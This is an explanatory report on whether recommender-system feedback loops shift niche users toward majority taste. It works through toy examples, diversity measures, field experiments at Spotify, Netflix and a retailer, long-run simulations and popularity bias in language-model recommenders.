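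Users may also resist having their tastes shifted. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to prevent this. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks and cites surveys in which users describe choosing content strategically. It also draws on the theory of hedonic adaptation, which holds that people return to a baseline after a temporary change. If that applies to taste, Mira might come to enjoy A while the service keeps playing it, then lose interest once it stops.

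Some evidence for a lasting effect comes from language models that simulate users. *SimUSER* (2025) had 50 such agents browse a service that recommended only action and horror films. They then tended to rate films in those genres higher than before, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches the exposure effect, in which people come to like things they see often. But the experiment is weak evidence about people, because a language model may have learned about the effect from its training text, or the pages it has just processed may influence its ratings.

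All of these models assume that users already know what they like. People often have to find out by trying things, and a recommender can slow that down. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) models consumers who learn their tastes from the combinations of goods they consume. Popularity-biased recommendations keep giving them the same goods together, which makes it hard to work out which ones they enjoy. Mira might also like D, a track that few people play. If the service never recommends D and she never comes across it herself, her plays will still look like those of a fan of C with some interest in hits, and she'll have no reason to see her own taste differently.

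## Why one user's variety can rise while everyone's choices converge

On her own, Mira plays only track C. When the service recommends tracks in proportion to past plays, she also plays A and B, so her listening is more varied even though both are more popular than her favourite. Recommenders can raise "diversity" by one measure and lower it by another, since researchers may use the word to mean the variety of each person's consumption, the concentration of total consumption on a few items, or the similarity between different people's histories.

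### Four listeners and four tracks

Suppose Ida, Jon, Kim and Lou each make ten plays a day. Without recommendations, each plays only their favourite track: Ida track 1, Jon track 2, Kim track 3 and Lou track 4. Track 1 then gets slightly ahead by luck, and the service recommends it to everyone except Ida, who already plays it and gets track 2 instead. All four now give three of their ten plays to the track recommended to them.

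| Listener | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 7 | 3 | | |
| Jon | 3 | 7 | | |
| Kim | 3 | | 7 | |
| Lou | 3 | | | 7 |
| **Total** | 16 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

Variety is measured within each listener's row, and every listener has gone from one track to two. Concentration is measured across the track totals, whose Gini coefficient has risen from 0 to 0.19. Similarity is measured by comparing listeners' rows, and the average Jaccard index across pairs has risen from 0 to 0.44. No two listeners had a track in common before. Now Ida and Jon have played the same two tracks, and every other pair shares one of the three tracks they have played between them.

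Other recommendations would have given other combinations:

| What the service recommends | Tracks per listener | Gini coefficient of totals | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Track 1 (track 2 for Ida) | 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| The next track along, different for each listener | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Track 1, which everyone follows for every play | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Fleder and Hosanagar found that individual variety can rise while total consumption becomes more concentrated, because a recommender can lead each person to products that are new to them while leading everyone to the same ones.

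### Which outcome is evidence of drift

A rise in one user's variety isn't evidence of drift toward majority taste, because variety can rise whether the user moves toward popular items or away from them. It rises when a niche listener starts playing hits, and also when a pop fan discovers jazz.

Concentration is weak evidence of drift toward majority taste. Niche users can drift without any rise in concentration, as Mira's case showed, and a hit's share can grow just because its existing fans play it more often.

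Of the three measures, rising similarity between users with different tastes comes closest to showing drift toward majority taste, because a niche user who drifts that way will share more items with the majority. But similarity can also rise without such drift. Ida, Jon, Kim and Lou have four equally common tastes, so there is no most common taste for them to drift toward, yet all three measures rise. To show drift, a study also has to identify which items people converge on and whose favourites those were.

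### More cross-buying and bigger best-sellers

Three large studies of live services measured different outcomes. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomised experiment at an online shop. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, used observational data on music listening for this question. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran a randomised experiment with Spotify podcasts.

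| Setting | Comparison | Variety per user | Concentration across items | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | Recommendations or none | No consistent change | Rose | Indirect evidence |
| Spotify music | Recommended or self-chosen listening | Lower when recommended | Not measured | Not measured |
| Spotify podcasts | Personalised or popular recommendations | Fell | Not a main outcome | Fell |

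The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. About 77% of the 1,138,238 users saw no recommendations. The rest saw a panel of products, usually six, on each item's page. For some users, collaborative filtering software chose these products using customers' viewing records, and for others it used purchase records. The software retrained every three days.

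According to the 2017 manuscript of Lee and Hosanagar's article, both panels increased concentration, the purchase-based panel more so. With that panel, the Gini coefficient across subcategories was 0.81 for toys, compared with 0.71 without recommendations, and 0.90 for films, music and books, compared with 0.85. The coefficient was higher in 15 of the shop's 16 departments, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. Across individual products rather than subcategories, concentration rose significantly in every department.

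They found no consistent change in the variety of what each customer bought, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. Only 16,774 people bought anything, and most of them bought a single item. In the automotive department, the average individual Gini coefficient was 0.9706 in all three groups. That is 33/34, the value for someone who buys from just one of 34 subcategories, so it appears that no automotive customer in any group bought from more than one.

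Lee and Hosanagar also recorded which subcategories the same customers bought from. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory's share of purchases was 5.6% instead of 2.2%. Between them, its buyers had also bought from 61 other subcategories instead of 43. They conclude that customers explored more, but that similar customers explored the same things.

This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A subcategory with more buyers will tend to have more such links anyway, and the study didn't measure how much customers' purchases overlapped.

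The film results also show how concentration differs from drift toward the mode. Action was the best-selling genre among customers who saw no recommendations, but comedy led among those who saw the purchase-based panel. Comedy's share of film sales in that group was 11 percentage points higher than action's share in the group without recommendations. If the group without recommendations shows what customers would choose for themselves, the panel concentrated sales on a genre that wasn't their first choice. But only 993 people bought films in the whole experiment, so the change in leading genre may be due to chance.

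Even the least popular quarter of subcategories sold more per user with recommendations than without, but popular ones gained more, so niche products' share of sales fell. Shoppers can add a popular item to an order without giving up an obscure one. These results may not carry over to music, because a listener with an hour to fill usually has to give up an obscure song to play a popular one.

### Narrower listening on Spotify

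Anderson and colleagues used the July 2019 records of more than 100 million Spotify users but limited their main comparisons to paying subscribers. They placed every song in a 40-dimensional space based on which songs people put in the same playlists. They then measured how closely each user's songs clustered around that user's average position.

For the vast majority of users, recommended listening was more tightly clustered than listening they had chosen themselves. "Recommended" here includes radio, charts and playlists made by editors, as well as personalised playlists. Users whose listening was broader a year later had generally shifted away from recommendations and toward their own playlists and collections.

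Anderson and colleagues stress that this doesn't show what caused the difference. People may choose recommendations when they want more of the same and search on their own when they want something else.

Narrow listening also isn't necessarily mainstream. On the report's one-dimensional taste map, a jazz fan who plays only tracks between 8.5 and 9.5 has narrow tastes but is far from the pop listeners at 2. If the service gets her to play some pop hits, her songs become more spread out, so her drift toward pop would count as a gain in variety by this measure.

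*Follow the guides* (2021) measures repetition and popularity separately for users of a music service. It finds that recommendations from algorithms and from editors may affect the variety of listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. It also compares users' histories with the programmes of popular French radio stations, which usually repeated songs more than users did but often played more songs by less popular artists.

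### Podcasts for 850,000 newcomers

Holtz and colleagues' experiment included 852,937 paying Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. One group got personalised suggestions based on their music listening and demographic details. The other got the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. The personalised group streamed 28.9% more podcasts on average.

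The researchers measured each listener's variety by Shannon entropy across 13 podcast categories:

$$-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of the person's listening in category $c$. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, a 70-30 split between two categories scores 0.61, and an even split scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

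Some of this gap may arise because personalised suggestions led more people to try a podcast, and someone who tries just one has little chance to show variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast whichever shelf they saw. Entropy still fell by 0.07 in this group.

They also report that "aggregate diversity" rose by almost 6%. This measures how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix in their group, so a rise means that listeners became less alike. It doesn't measure how concentrated listening is across podcasts. The two results are partly connected, because lower individual variety can by itself raise this measure. A person who sticks to one category will usually be further from the average mix than someone who samples several.

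Personalisation therefore kept people's listening more distinct than lists of popular podcasts did. This doesn't conflict with the retail experiment, which compared recommendations with no recommendations. As in the taste-map simulation, a recommender's effect depends on what it replaces.

The podcast experiment also left out most of the feedback loop. The suggestions stayed the same throughout the two weeks, and the shelf disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast. Entropy was also 3.3% lower for podcasts that people started from other parts of the app, which is some sign of a wider effect. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations might affect users' preferences, but some users may simply have found a podcast on the shelf and later returned to it through search or their library.

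### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

These experiments were too short to show what happens when a recommender retrains for years on choices it has influenced. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated this in October 2025 with Amazon purchase histories, then extended the work to Last.fm listening in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, from February 2026. Each simulated user made as many purchases or plays each day as the real person had, and saw 20 recommendations at a time. The recommenders retrained every month for 24 months, and the researchers tried follow rates from 0 to 1.

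The Amazon "items" are whole product categories, such as coffee or vitamins. On Last.fm they are artists.

In the October simulations, a higher follow rate (r) made each person's purchases more even. The average individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower at r = 1 than at r = 0, depending on the recommender. Total purchases usually became more concentrated. The change in similarity between users varied most across recommenders, from a rise of up to 110% under LightGCN, a method that learns from the network of users and items, to a fall of up to 33% under NeuMF, which adds a neural network to matrix factorisation. Individual purchases became more even under every recommender, so that measure couldn't be used to identify which ones made users more alike.

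The individual Gini coefficient in these papers is calculated only over items the user has already consumed, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. A user who buys equally often from each of 20 popular categories gets a coefficient of 0, the most varied score possible, even if everyone else buys from the same 20. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the apparent rise in individual variety mostly reflects repeated purchases of a few popular items.

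The February simulations gave very different results for the two data sets. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient for total purchases rose from 0.71 at r = 0 to 0.95 at r = 1 under SpectralCF, another network method. SpectralCF was also one of the three recommenders that more than doubled the overlap between users. On Last.fm, concentration and overlap changed much less.

One likely reason is that the recommenders used different amounts of the catalogue. In the initial tests on Amazon, those three systems recommended from only 2%, 4% and 7% of the categories, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of artists and had little effect on similarity, while the system with the lowest coverage, 7%, produced the largest increase in similarity. Users who choose from the same few items will become more alike, and a system that recommends so little of the catalogue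 probably can't serve unusual tastes.

Amazon and Last.fm also differed in who accounted for the extra consumption of popular items. On Amazon, the top categories gained new buyers while less popular ones gained fewer or none, which fits a drift toward popular items. On Last.fm, the most popular artists gained plays but almost no new listeners, so the increase came mainly from existing listeners playing them more. That kind of increase doesn't show whether niche users are joining the majority.

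### Does variety fall without a recommender?

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* concludes that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume, because variety fell from month to month whenever the follow rate stayed fixed. Comparing follow rates at the end of the two years suggests that recommendations make individual consumption more varied, but the paper argues that this comparison is misleading.

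The paper reports this decline for all follow rates, and the rates it tested include 0. At r = 0, users never take a recommendation, so the recommender can't be causing the decline there. It therefore can't be the sole cause at other rates either. The paper also says that the decline followed a similar course whatever the follow rate, which suggests that much of it has another cause. (Its separate curves for each recommender cover only r = 0.2 and r = 0.8, so they don't help to isolate the case without recommendations.)

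The measure may be part of the explanation. A shopper might always make half her purchases in one favourite category and the other half in categories she has never tried. After ten purchases, she has bought five times from her favourite and once from each of five others, which gives an individual Gini coefficient of 0.33. After 100, she has bought 50 times from her favourite and once from each of 50 others, and the coefficient is 0.48. By this measure her variety has fallen, although her habits are the same and she has now tried 51 categories instead of six.

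The way simulated users choose for themselves is another possible cause. They pick from a set of items in which 40% are popular with all users that month, 40% are the ones they have consumed most often, and 20% are random items they haven't tried. The chance that user $u$ picks item $i$ from this set is proportional to $e^{V_{ui}/\tau}$, where τ controls how random the choice is and

$$V_{ui}=c_u+G_u\ln(1+s_i)+\frac{\lambda}{1+s_i}+\text{noise}.$$

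Here $s_i$ is the item's total consumption by all users and $G_u$ is the user's individual Gini coefficient. The λ term boosts rare items. The term $c_u$, the user's average number of interactions, is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which item the user picks.

Personal taste affects a user's choices mainly through the items already in their history. Popularity influences both which items are available and which of those the user picks.

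The formula also makes popularity matter more to users whose consumption is already uneven. If τ is 1 and we ignore noise and the boost for rare items, a user with a Gini coefficient of 0.2 is about 2.5 times as likely to pick an item with 1,000 past purchases as one with ten. A user with a coefficient of 0.6 is about 15 times as likely. Choosing popular items more often can make a user's history even more uneven, which strengthens the effect. The simulation therefore contains a popularity feedback loop even when nobody follows a recommendation.

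In these simulations, users with a follow rate of 0 (r = 0) behave more like shoppers who keep an eye on a best-seller list than like people following their own tastes. Comparing them with users at r = 1 therefore measures what a recommender adds to an existing pull toward popular items. Its effect on people who would otherwise ignore popularity may be different.

The same problem affects similarity over time. On Amazon, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* reports that users became more alike at every follow rate, again including 0. Some increase is likely in any case, because two people who keep shopping among 1,448 categories will eventually have many in common. In the October simulations, however, similarity under NeuMF stayed flat for two years at r = 0.8, so the increase isn't inevitable.

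Chaney and colleagues' simulation avoids much of this difficulty because it uses ideal recommendations for users with fixed tastes as its baseline. The extra overlap in its results is therefore better evidence of convergence than the decline in individual variety here.

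## Whether personalisation prevents the drift

In many of the examples so far, a service recommends its most-played track to everyone, but large services personalise their recommendations. Netflix, for example, chooses and orders the rows on its homepage, and the titles within each row, separately for each subscriber. If a music service knew that Mira likes only track C and recommended only C, she would play C whether or not she followed the recommendation, and her listening wouldn't drift. The simple popularity argument may therefore describe a system that no large service runs.

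Perfect personalisation would indeed stop the drift, but even a small leak of popularity can matter. In the earlier retraining example, half of Mira's recommendations followed the service's overall mix of plays, in which C has 10%, and half matched her profile. If the first share is m instead of half, C's long-run share of her listening is

$$c=\frac{1-r+0.1\,rm}{1-r(1-m)}.$$

| Recommendations that follow overall plays (m) | C's share at r = 0.3 | C's share at r = 0.8 |
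|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% |
| 25% | 91% | 55% |
| 50% | 84% | 40% |
| All | 73% | 28% |

At r = 0.8, personalising nine recommendations in ten still leaves Mira playing C only 74% of the time.

Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, according to Aridor and colleagues, so even small effects of popularity on those recommendations could add up. This doesn't mean r is 0.8, because viewers would have picked many of those titles anyway. Popularity can influence personalised recommendations when a service groups similar users, when its model is too small to represent an unusual taste, or when it has too little data to be sure of one.

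### Similar users agree on the hits

Suppose a service correctly matches Fay with 50 other jazz lovers and ranks tracks by how many of them play each one. Each listener plays eight of the catalogue's 40 jazz tracks, picked at random, so an average jazz track is played by ten of them, and even the most popular rarely reaches 20. But 30 of the 50 also play this month's pop hit. The hit therefore ranks first, even though the group plays far more jazz than pop, because their jazz plays are spread over many tracks.

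*Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* (2022) tested four methods, two of them based on similar users, on music, film, book and anime data. In all 16 combinations of method and dataset, and in all three user groups, more popular items were recommended more often. The relationship was strong in every case but one. This doesn't prove popularity bias, because popular items suit more people and a perfect recommender would also suggest them more often. The study by Abdollahpouri and colleagues, described earlier, provides better evidence because it compared recommendations with users' own histories.

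### Models too small for a minority taste

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) point out in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that matrix factorisation can produce only two rankings if it uses a single number for each user and item. Each score is the user's number times the item's number, so all users with positive numbers get the items in the same order, and all users with negative numbers get the reverse. Those two orders are the popularity ranking and its opposite.

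A small example shows why a model favours the majority's taste. Suppose 80 listeners have each played all ten pop tracks and 20 have each played all ten jazz tracks. A model that describes each listener with two numbers can reproduce these plays exactly. With only one number per listener, it makes the smallest total error by fitting the 800 pop plays and ignoring the 200 jazz plays. If the jazz listeners have also played the biggest pop hit, their single number becomes positive, and the model ranks every pop track above every jazz track for them.

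A model that uses more numbers to describe each user can produce more rankings. With two numbers per user, it can produce at most $n^4$ different top-ten lists from $n$ items, out of roughly $n^{10}$ possible ones. But this particular limit disappears at five numbers per user, so it can't by itself explain the bias that Ohsaka and Togashi measured in much larger models.

In one study, researchers trained matrix factorisation models with between 64 and 4,096 numbers per user on catalogues of about 20,000 films and 41,000 songs. The small models recommended items that were much more popular, and 64 is a normal size in practice. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they recommended, so a developer who checked only accuracy might choose the narrower one.

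Ohsaka and Togashi also simulated the feedback loop, starting with half of each user's history. In each round, they recommended 50 new items to each user, added those the user had consumed in the full data, and retrained the models. At first, the models with 128 and 256 numbers per user were only slightly better than the one with 64 at finding what users liked, and on the film data they were worse, but they pulled ahead over the next few rounds. On the song data, recommendations from the smallest model kept adding information about users, but only from a small part of the catalogue. Academic tests usually cover only the first round, when the difference is hardest to see.

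A larger model also needs the right data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a service missing certain key observations about a minority group may estimate that the group has no interest in any of its actual favourites. The service then never recommends those items, so it doesn't collect the data that would correct the mistake.

### Falling back on popular items

In Haupt's model, described earlier, the service falls back on majority content when its data about a user are noisy. But a service can have plenty of data about a user and still have little about the items she would like.

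Aridor and colleagues show how this produces a preference for hits in an appendix to their Netflix paper. Their recommender is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior expectation and adjusts it according to how reliable the new evidence is. It gives title $j$ the following score for user $i$:

$$s_{ij}=\mu_j+\frac{\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}{1+\delta\lambda_j\sigma^2}\,\eta_{ij}.$$

Here the recommender has the exact value of $\mu_j$, the title's general appeal, but only a noisy signal, $\eta_{ij}$, of how much more or less this user would like it than average. The fraction in front of the signal is the weight it gets, which rises with the quality of the technology, δ, and with the amount of data about the title, $\lambda_j$. σ² measures how much personal tastes vary. The recommender suggests the title with the highest score.

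Suppose two viewers, Omar and Pia, would each get a value of 2 from the current hit and 3 from a personal favourite. Omar's favourite is moderately popular, with a general appeal of 1 and λ = 1. Pia's is obscure, with a general appeal of 0 and λ = 0.1. Let σ² be 1, and suppose the signals happen to be exactly right. The recommender still discounts them, because it has no way to detect that they are exact.

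| Quality of technology (δ) | Score of the hit | Omar's favourite | Pia's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.96 | 2.50 |

Without useful technology, everyone gets the hit. The technology has to pass 1 to help Omar and 20 to help Pia, although both would gain equally from a better recommendation. An improvement from 0.5 to 2 therefore gives Omar his favourite but leaves Pia with the hit.

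This recommender favours hits, though nobody designed it to, because a hit is the safer prediction from the data it has. It would therefore default to hits even in a service whose engineers had no wish to promote popular titles.

The model leaves out the feedback loop, because it keeps the amount of data about each title fixed. On a live service, recommending the hit to Pia would add data about the hit and none about her favourite, which could make the gap worse. But the model is too pessimistic in treating each user's tastes for different titles as unrelated. Real recommenders depend on clues such as Pia's love of one obscure film to predict whether she would like another.

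### The Netflix experiment

Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found that field tests of popularity bias are very rare. Aridor and colleagues reported an important exception in November 2026, an experiment that covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other got the live version, which Netflix continued to improve.

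The improvements were routine. Engineers changed the ranking model's design and training, the weight it gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, and the information it used about users and titles. They also added specialised ranking models for particular parts of the product. None of the changes targeted titles by popularity.

The researchers ranked titles by total plays in both groups during the experiment. They called the top 5% "superstars", the next 45% the "middle-tail" and the bottom half the "long-tail". In a catalogue of 7,000 titles, about the size of Netflix's in the United States, these tiers would contain 350, 3,150 and 3,500 titles.

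| Outcome | Updated recommender compared with frozen one |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (Herfindahl–Hirschman index) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (same index) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Total plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

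Recommendations and plays both moved from superstars to the middle-tail, while the long-tail hardly changed. The Bayesian model predicts this for a service that has already matched most fans of hits and is now learning to serve people like Omar. Plays changed much less than recommendations, probably because viewers also search, return to series they have started and ignore much of what the homepage shows them.

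Viewers seem to have welcomed the new suggestions. The number of titles they watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes rose by about 1.3%, and they gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the average title they played was no better a match, and by two measures it was slightly worse. Aridor and colleagues suggest this is because the better recommendations led people to start titles they would otherwise have skipped.

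The experiment is strong evidence that improving a mature recommender can spread consumption out. But both groups had personalised recommendations, so it can't show whether either recommender concentrates viewing more than having no recommender would. Both could steer viewers toward hits, the updated one less strongly. Sixty days is also a short time to observe a loop that works through repeated retraining, although the gains in viewing held steady or grew from week to week.

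It doesn't show what happened to niche viewers either, because it sorts only titles. A fan of crime dramas might swap a hit series for a less famous one without any change in taste. A fan of silent films might get more of those moderately popular crime dramas. Both changes would appear in the averages as a shift to the middle-tail.

The paper doesn't say whether the two groups' recommenders were trained on separate data. Most Netflix members had the updated version. If the frozen recommender was still being trained on their viewing too, its training data would have included any spread in consumption that the updated version caused, and the measured difference would understate the long-run effect. A clean test of the feedback loop would train each recommender only on data from the group it served.

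All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and the company has an interest in showing that its recommender helps both viewers and less famous titles. The experiment was large and randomised, so its main results are hard to dismiss on that ground, but outsiders can't use the data to study niche viewers separately.

### What older recommenders would do on Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) compares today's Netflix recommender with much cruder ones. The researchers fitted a model of viewing choices to data on about two million American users and 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a title's appeal depends on the viewer's history and increases if the homepage recommends it. To separate this increase from the viewer's own taste, the researchers used the small random variations that Netflix builds into its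 recommendations.

They checked the model against a separate experiment that showed some kinds of title more often and others less often, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. The researchers then used it to estimate the effect of replacing the current recommender:

| Replacement | Chance of watching anything on a given day | Herfindahl–Hirschman index | Gini coefficient |
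|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation is personalised, yet it would concentrate viewing almost as much as showing everyone the most popular titles. Personalisation alone therefore doesn't prevent concentration, and much depends on how good it is. Barlacchi and colleagues also found large differences between personalised recommenders in their simulations.

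The Gini coefficient hardly changes in any row, probably because thousands of titles get very little viewing under every recommender. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index depends mainly on the most-watched titles, which is where the recommenders differ.

The comparison with random titles is the objection's best support. Random recommendations don't favour hits, and the current recommender produces viewing that is only slightly more concentrated. But the comparison doesn't show what people would watch without recommenders, because the model estimates their tastes from viewing histories built up over years of following Netflix's suggestions. Those histories may already contain some drift.

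The study used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so the 37.5% isn't an estimate of what Netflix's own system did in 2015. The model also gives a recommended title the same boost for every viewer, whereas some people may be much easier to persuade. And it compares the recommenders at one point in time, without letting each one retrain on the viewing it produces.

Viewers are much more likely to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them than an average viewer is without a recommendation, and Zielnicki and colleagues also estimated what causes this gap. About 51% of it exists because the recommender picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 42% arises because the chosen viewers respond more strongly to it. This last effect was largest for moderately popular titles. The researchers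 suggest that hits appeal to nearly everyone anyway and that the smallest titles may be too niche to target well.

### When convergence reflects shared information

Users can become more alike because a recommender helps them find good items, not only because of popularity bias. If a film is excellent but little known, recommending it to everyone will make their viewing histories more similar while giving them something they like.

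*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, which Aridor and colleagues wrote before the Netflix studies, separates this effect from the popularity loop. In its model, each item's value has a shared part and a personal part. There are 200 items arranged in a circle, and each user consumes 20 different ones, one at a time. Users don't know in advance how much they will like an item, but they learn something about its neighbours by trying it.

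Suppose a four-item version of the model in which all items look equally good at first, and a user tries one. If that item is worth 0.5 and adjacent items have a correlation of 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the item opposite, so she tries a neighbour next. If the first item is worth −0.5 instead, the opposite item has a higher expected value than the neighbours, but she is less certain about it. A user who is cautious enough will still choose a neighbour. People can therefore get stuck in one part of the catalogue even without a recommender.

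The researchers simulated users with no recommendations, with an ordinary recommender based on the shared part of every item's value, and with an "oracle" based on exactly what each user would enjoy. With the ordinary recommender, each person's consumption covered more of the circle than with no recommendations. But everyone received the same information about the shared part, so their histories overlapped more.

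The overlap was lowest without recommendations, higher with the oracle and highest with the ordinary recommender. Since the oracle gives every user their best remaining item, some of the convergence is just people finding things they like. Users without a recommender overlapped too little because they missed good items, while the ordinary recommender produced too much overlap because it captured users' shared tastes but not their differences.

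A rise in similarity alone therefore does not show harmful drift, which is a reason to measure it against ideal recommendations, as Chaney and colleagues did.

The recommender in the model, however, has exact values for the shared part, while real services have to estimate it from what people consume. The model also has no groups such as a pop majority and a jazz minority, because personal tastes vary at random around the shared part. With 80 pop listeners and 20 jazz listeners, an estimate of shared quality would mostly reflect what the pop listeners like.

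### Recommenders built on language models

Language models can learn about items from text as well as from consumption data, so they might recognise that a record suits Fay even if hardly anyone has played it. But *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that popular items probably also appear more often in the training text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that off-the-shelf language models often show less popularity bias than traditional recommenders but can also amplify it.

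Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, gave ChatGPT lists of what users liked and asked for 50 recommendations. The table shows how many recorded interactions the average item in the top ten had, with RP3β as the most accurate collaborative filter in all three tests:

| Recommender | Books | Music | Films |
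|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 32 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| RP3β | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| Most popular items | 138 | 348 | 182 |

ChatGPT-4 favoured popular items, but slightly less than RP3β did. It was more accurate than RP3β on books, slightly less accurate on music and much less accurate on films. Results were mixed for users with at most ten recorded interactions, who should be the most affected by popular defaults. For these users, ChatGPT-4's suggestions were less popular than RP3β's for music (70 against 108) but more popular for films (103 against 65). These models are now old. GPT-4 had also memorised much of a closely related film data set, so the film results may partly reflect recall.

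*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) tested for popularity bias by comparing language models' correct predictions with their errors. Less popular items made up a smaller share of the correct predictions than of the errors, so the models were worse at finding the right item when it was less popular.

Popularity bias looks much stronger in systems that developers train further on consumption records. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (Yin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined three such recommenders on Amazon purchases, and the most popular fifth of items made up more than 97% of their recommendations. A fair list would also contain many popular items, since people buy them often, but one of the systems was up to 45 times as likely to find the right item when it was popular as when it wasn't.

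These systems write out an item's code one piece at a time, and similar items share pieces. Training rewards the pieces that occur in people's purchases, so those belonging to popular items get most of the reinforcement. Whenever the code could continue toward either a popular item or an obscure one, the system favours the popular one too much, and these errors multiply with each step. If a user is twice as likely to want the popular item, and the system exaggerates those odds by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, it ends up treating the popular item as about ten times as likely. *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking* (2026) measured an average amplification of 246% per step for the most popular group of pieces.

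Yin and colleagues conclude that making the language model larger doesn't solve the problem, although their results show some improvement. When they increased one system from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the average popularity of its recommendations fell by a third. Its success rate for less popular items rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, which is still far below its 12% rate for all items.

People also ask chatbots what to buy. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 shopping questions for the Italian market to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, and collected 19,200 answers. The 20% of brands with the most Google searches received 28% to 56% of the mentions, which is 1.4 to 2.8 times what they would have received if every brand had appeared equally often. Letting the models search the web didn't remove this advantage.

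That may be no more than shoppers' tastes warrant, because well-known brands may suit more people. The study also counted only brands that at least one chatbot had mentioned five or more times, so it left out brands the chatbots almost never suggest.

A second test came closer to isolating the effect of the brand name. Monaco and colleagues asked four models to rank five product pages. When they replaced the real brand on one page with an invented one and kept the facts the same, the page dropped in the ranking. A new company would be at a similar disadvantage even if its product were identical to an established company's. The disadvantage could also reinforce itself, since people write more about products that sell well, and later models learn from that text. None of these studies followed a language model through that cycle.

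## When the shift harms users and creators

When the service always recommends track A, Mira, the fan of track C, gives it three plays in ten. It's a further question whether this makes her worse off. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The feedback loop leads niche users to consume more of what the majority likes.
2. Those items suit niche users less than what they would otherwise have consumed.
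3. Nothing else makes up for the worse fit.
4. The loss falls on niche users because there are few of them.

If the first three steps hold, niche users lose, and the fourth is what makes the loss look unfair. Simulations support the first step well, and live services much less. The second and third steps depend on what a play is worth to the person, which consumption records hardly show. Taking a recommendation harms a user only if

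$$\text{loss of fit} > \text{gain in quality} + \text{effort saved} + \text{value of sharing} + \text{liking acquired}.$$

Every term on the right is an objection to the argument.

### What could make up for a worse fit

One objection is that quality can matter more than genre, so a jazz fan may enjoy a superb pop record more than a dull jazz record. Fletcher and colleagues cite research in which popularity bias helped the best products rank highest. But this objection applies only to items the user hasn't tried. Mira knows A and still plays C whenever she chooses for herself, so she has already taken A's quality into account.

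**Effort.** Suppose Mira wants something new. Unfamiliar tracks are worth anything from 0 to 10 to her, with all values equally likely, and trying one takes effort equivalent to 0.8 on the same scale. Her best policy is to keep trying tracks until she finds one worth at least 6. On average, this takes 2.5 tries, or 2 in effort, and leads to a track worth 8, so searching has a net value of 6. A recommended hit worth 7 suits her less than the track she would find on average, but she is better off taking it. If each try took only 0.2 in effort, searching would have a net value of 8, and she would be better off searching.

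Saving users effort is a good reason to have a recommender, but a weaker reason to recommend hits. A service that offered Mira a jazz track worth 9 would have saved her the same effort. The hit can therefore leave her better off than she would be with no recommender, but worse off than with a better one.

**Sharing.** Fleder and Hosanagar point out that people who watch the same films can discuss them, so a recommender that sends everyone to the same films may do some good. If this benefit is large, people may want only so much diversity. The benefit to Mira depends on who she talks to. If her friends are jazz fans, a pop hit gives them little to discuss, and her thirtieth play of it probably adds nothing to any conversation.

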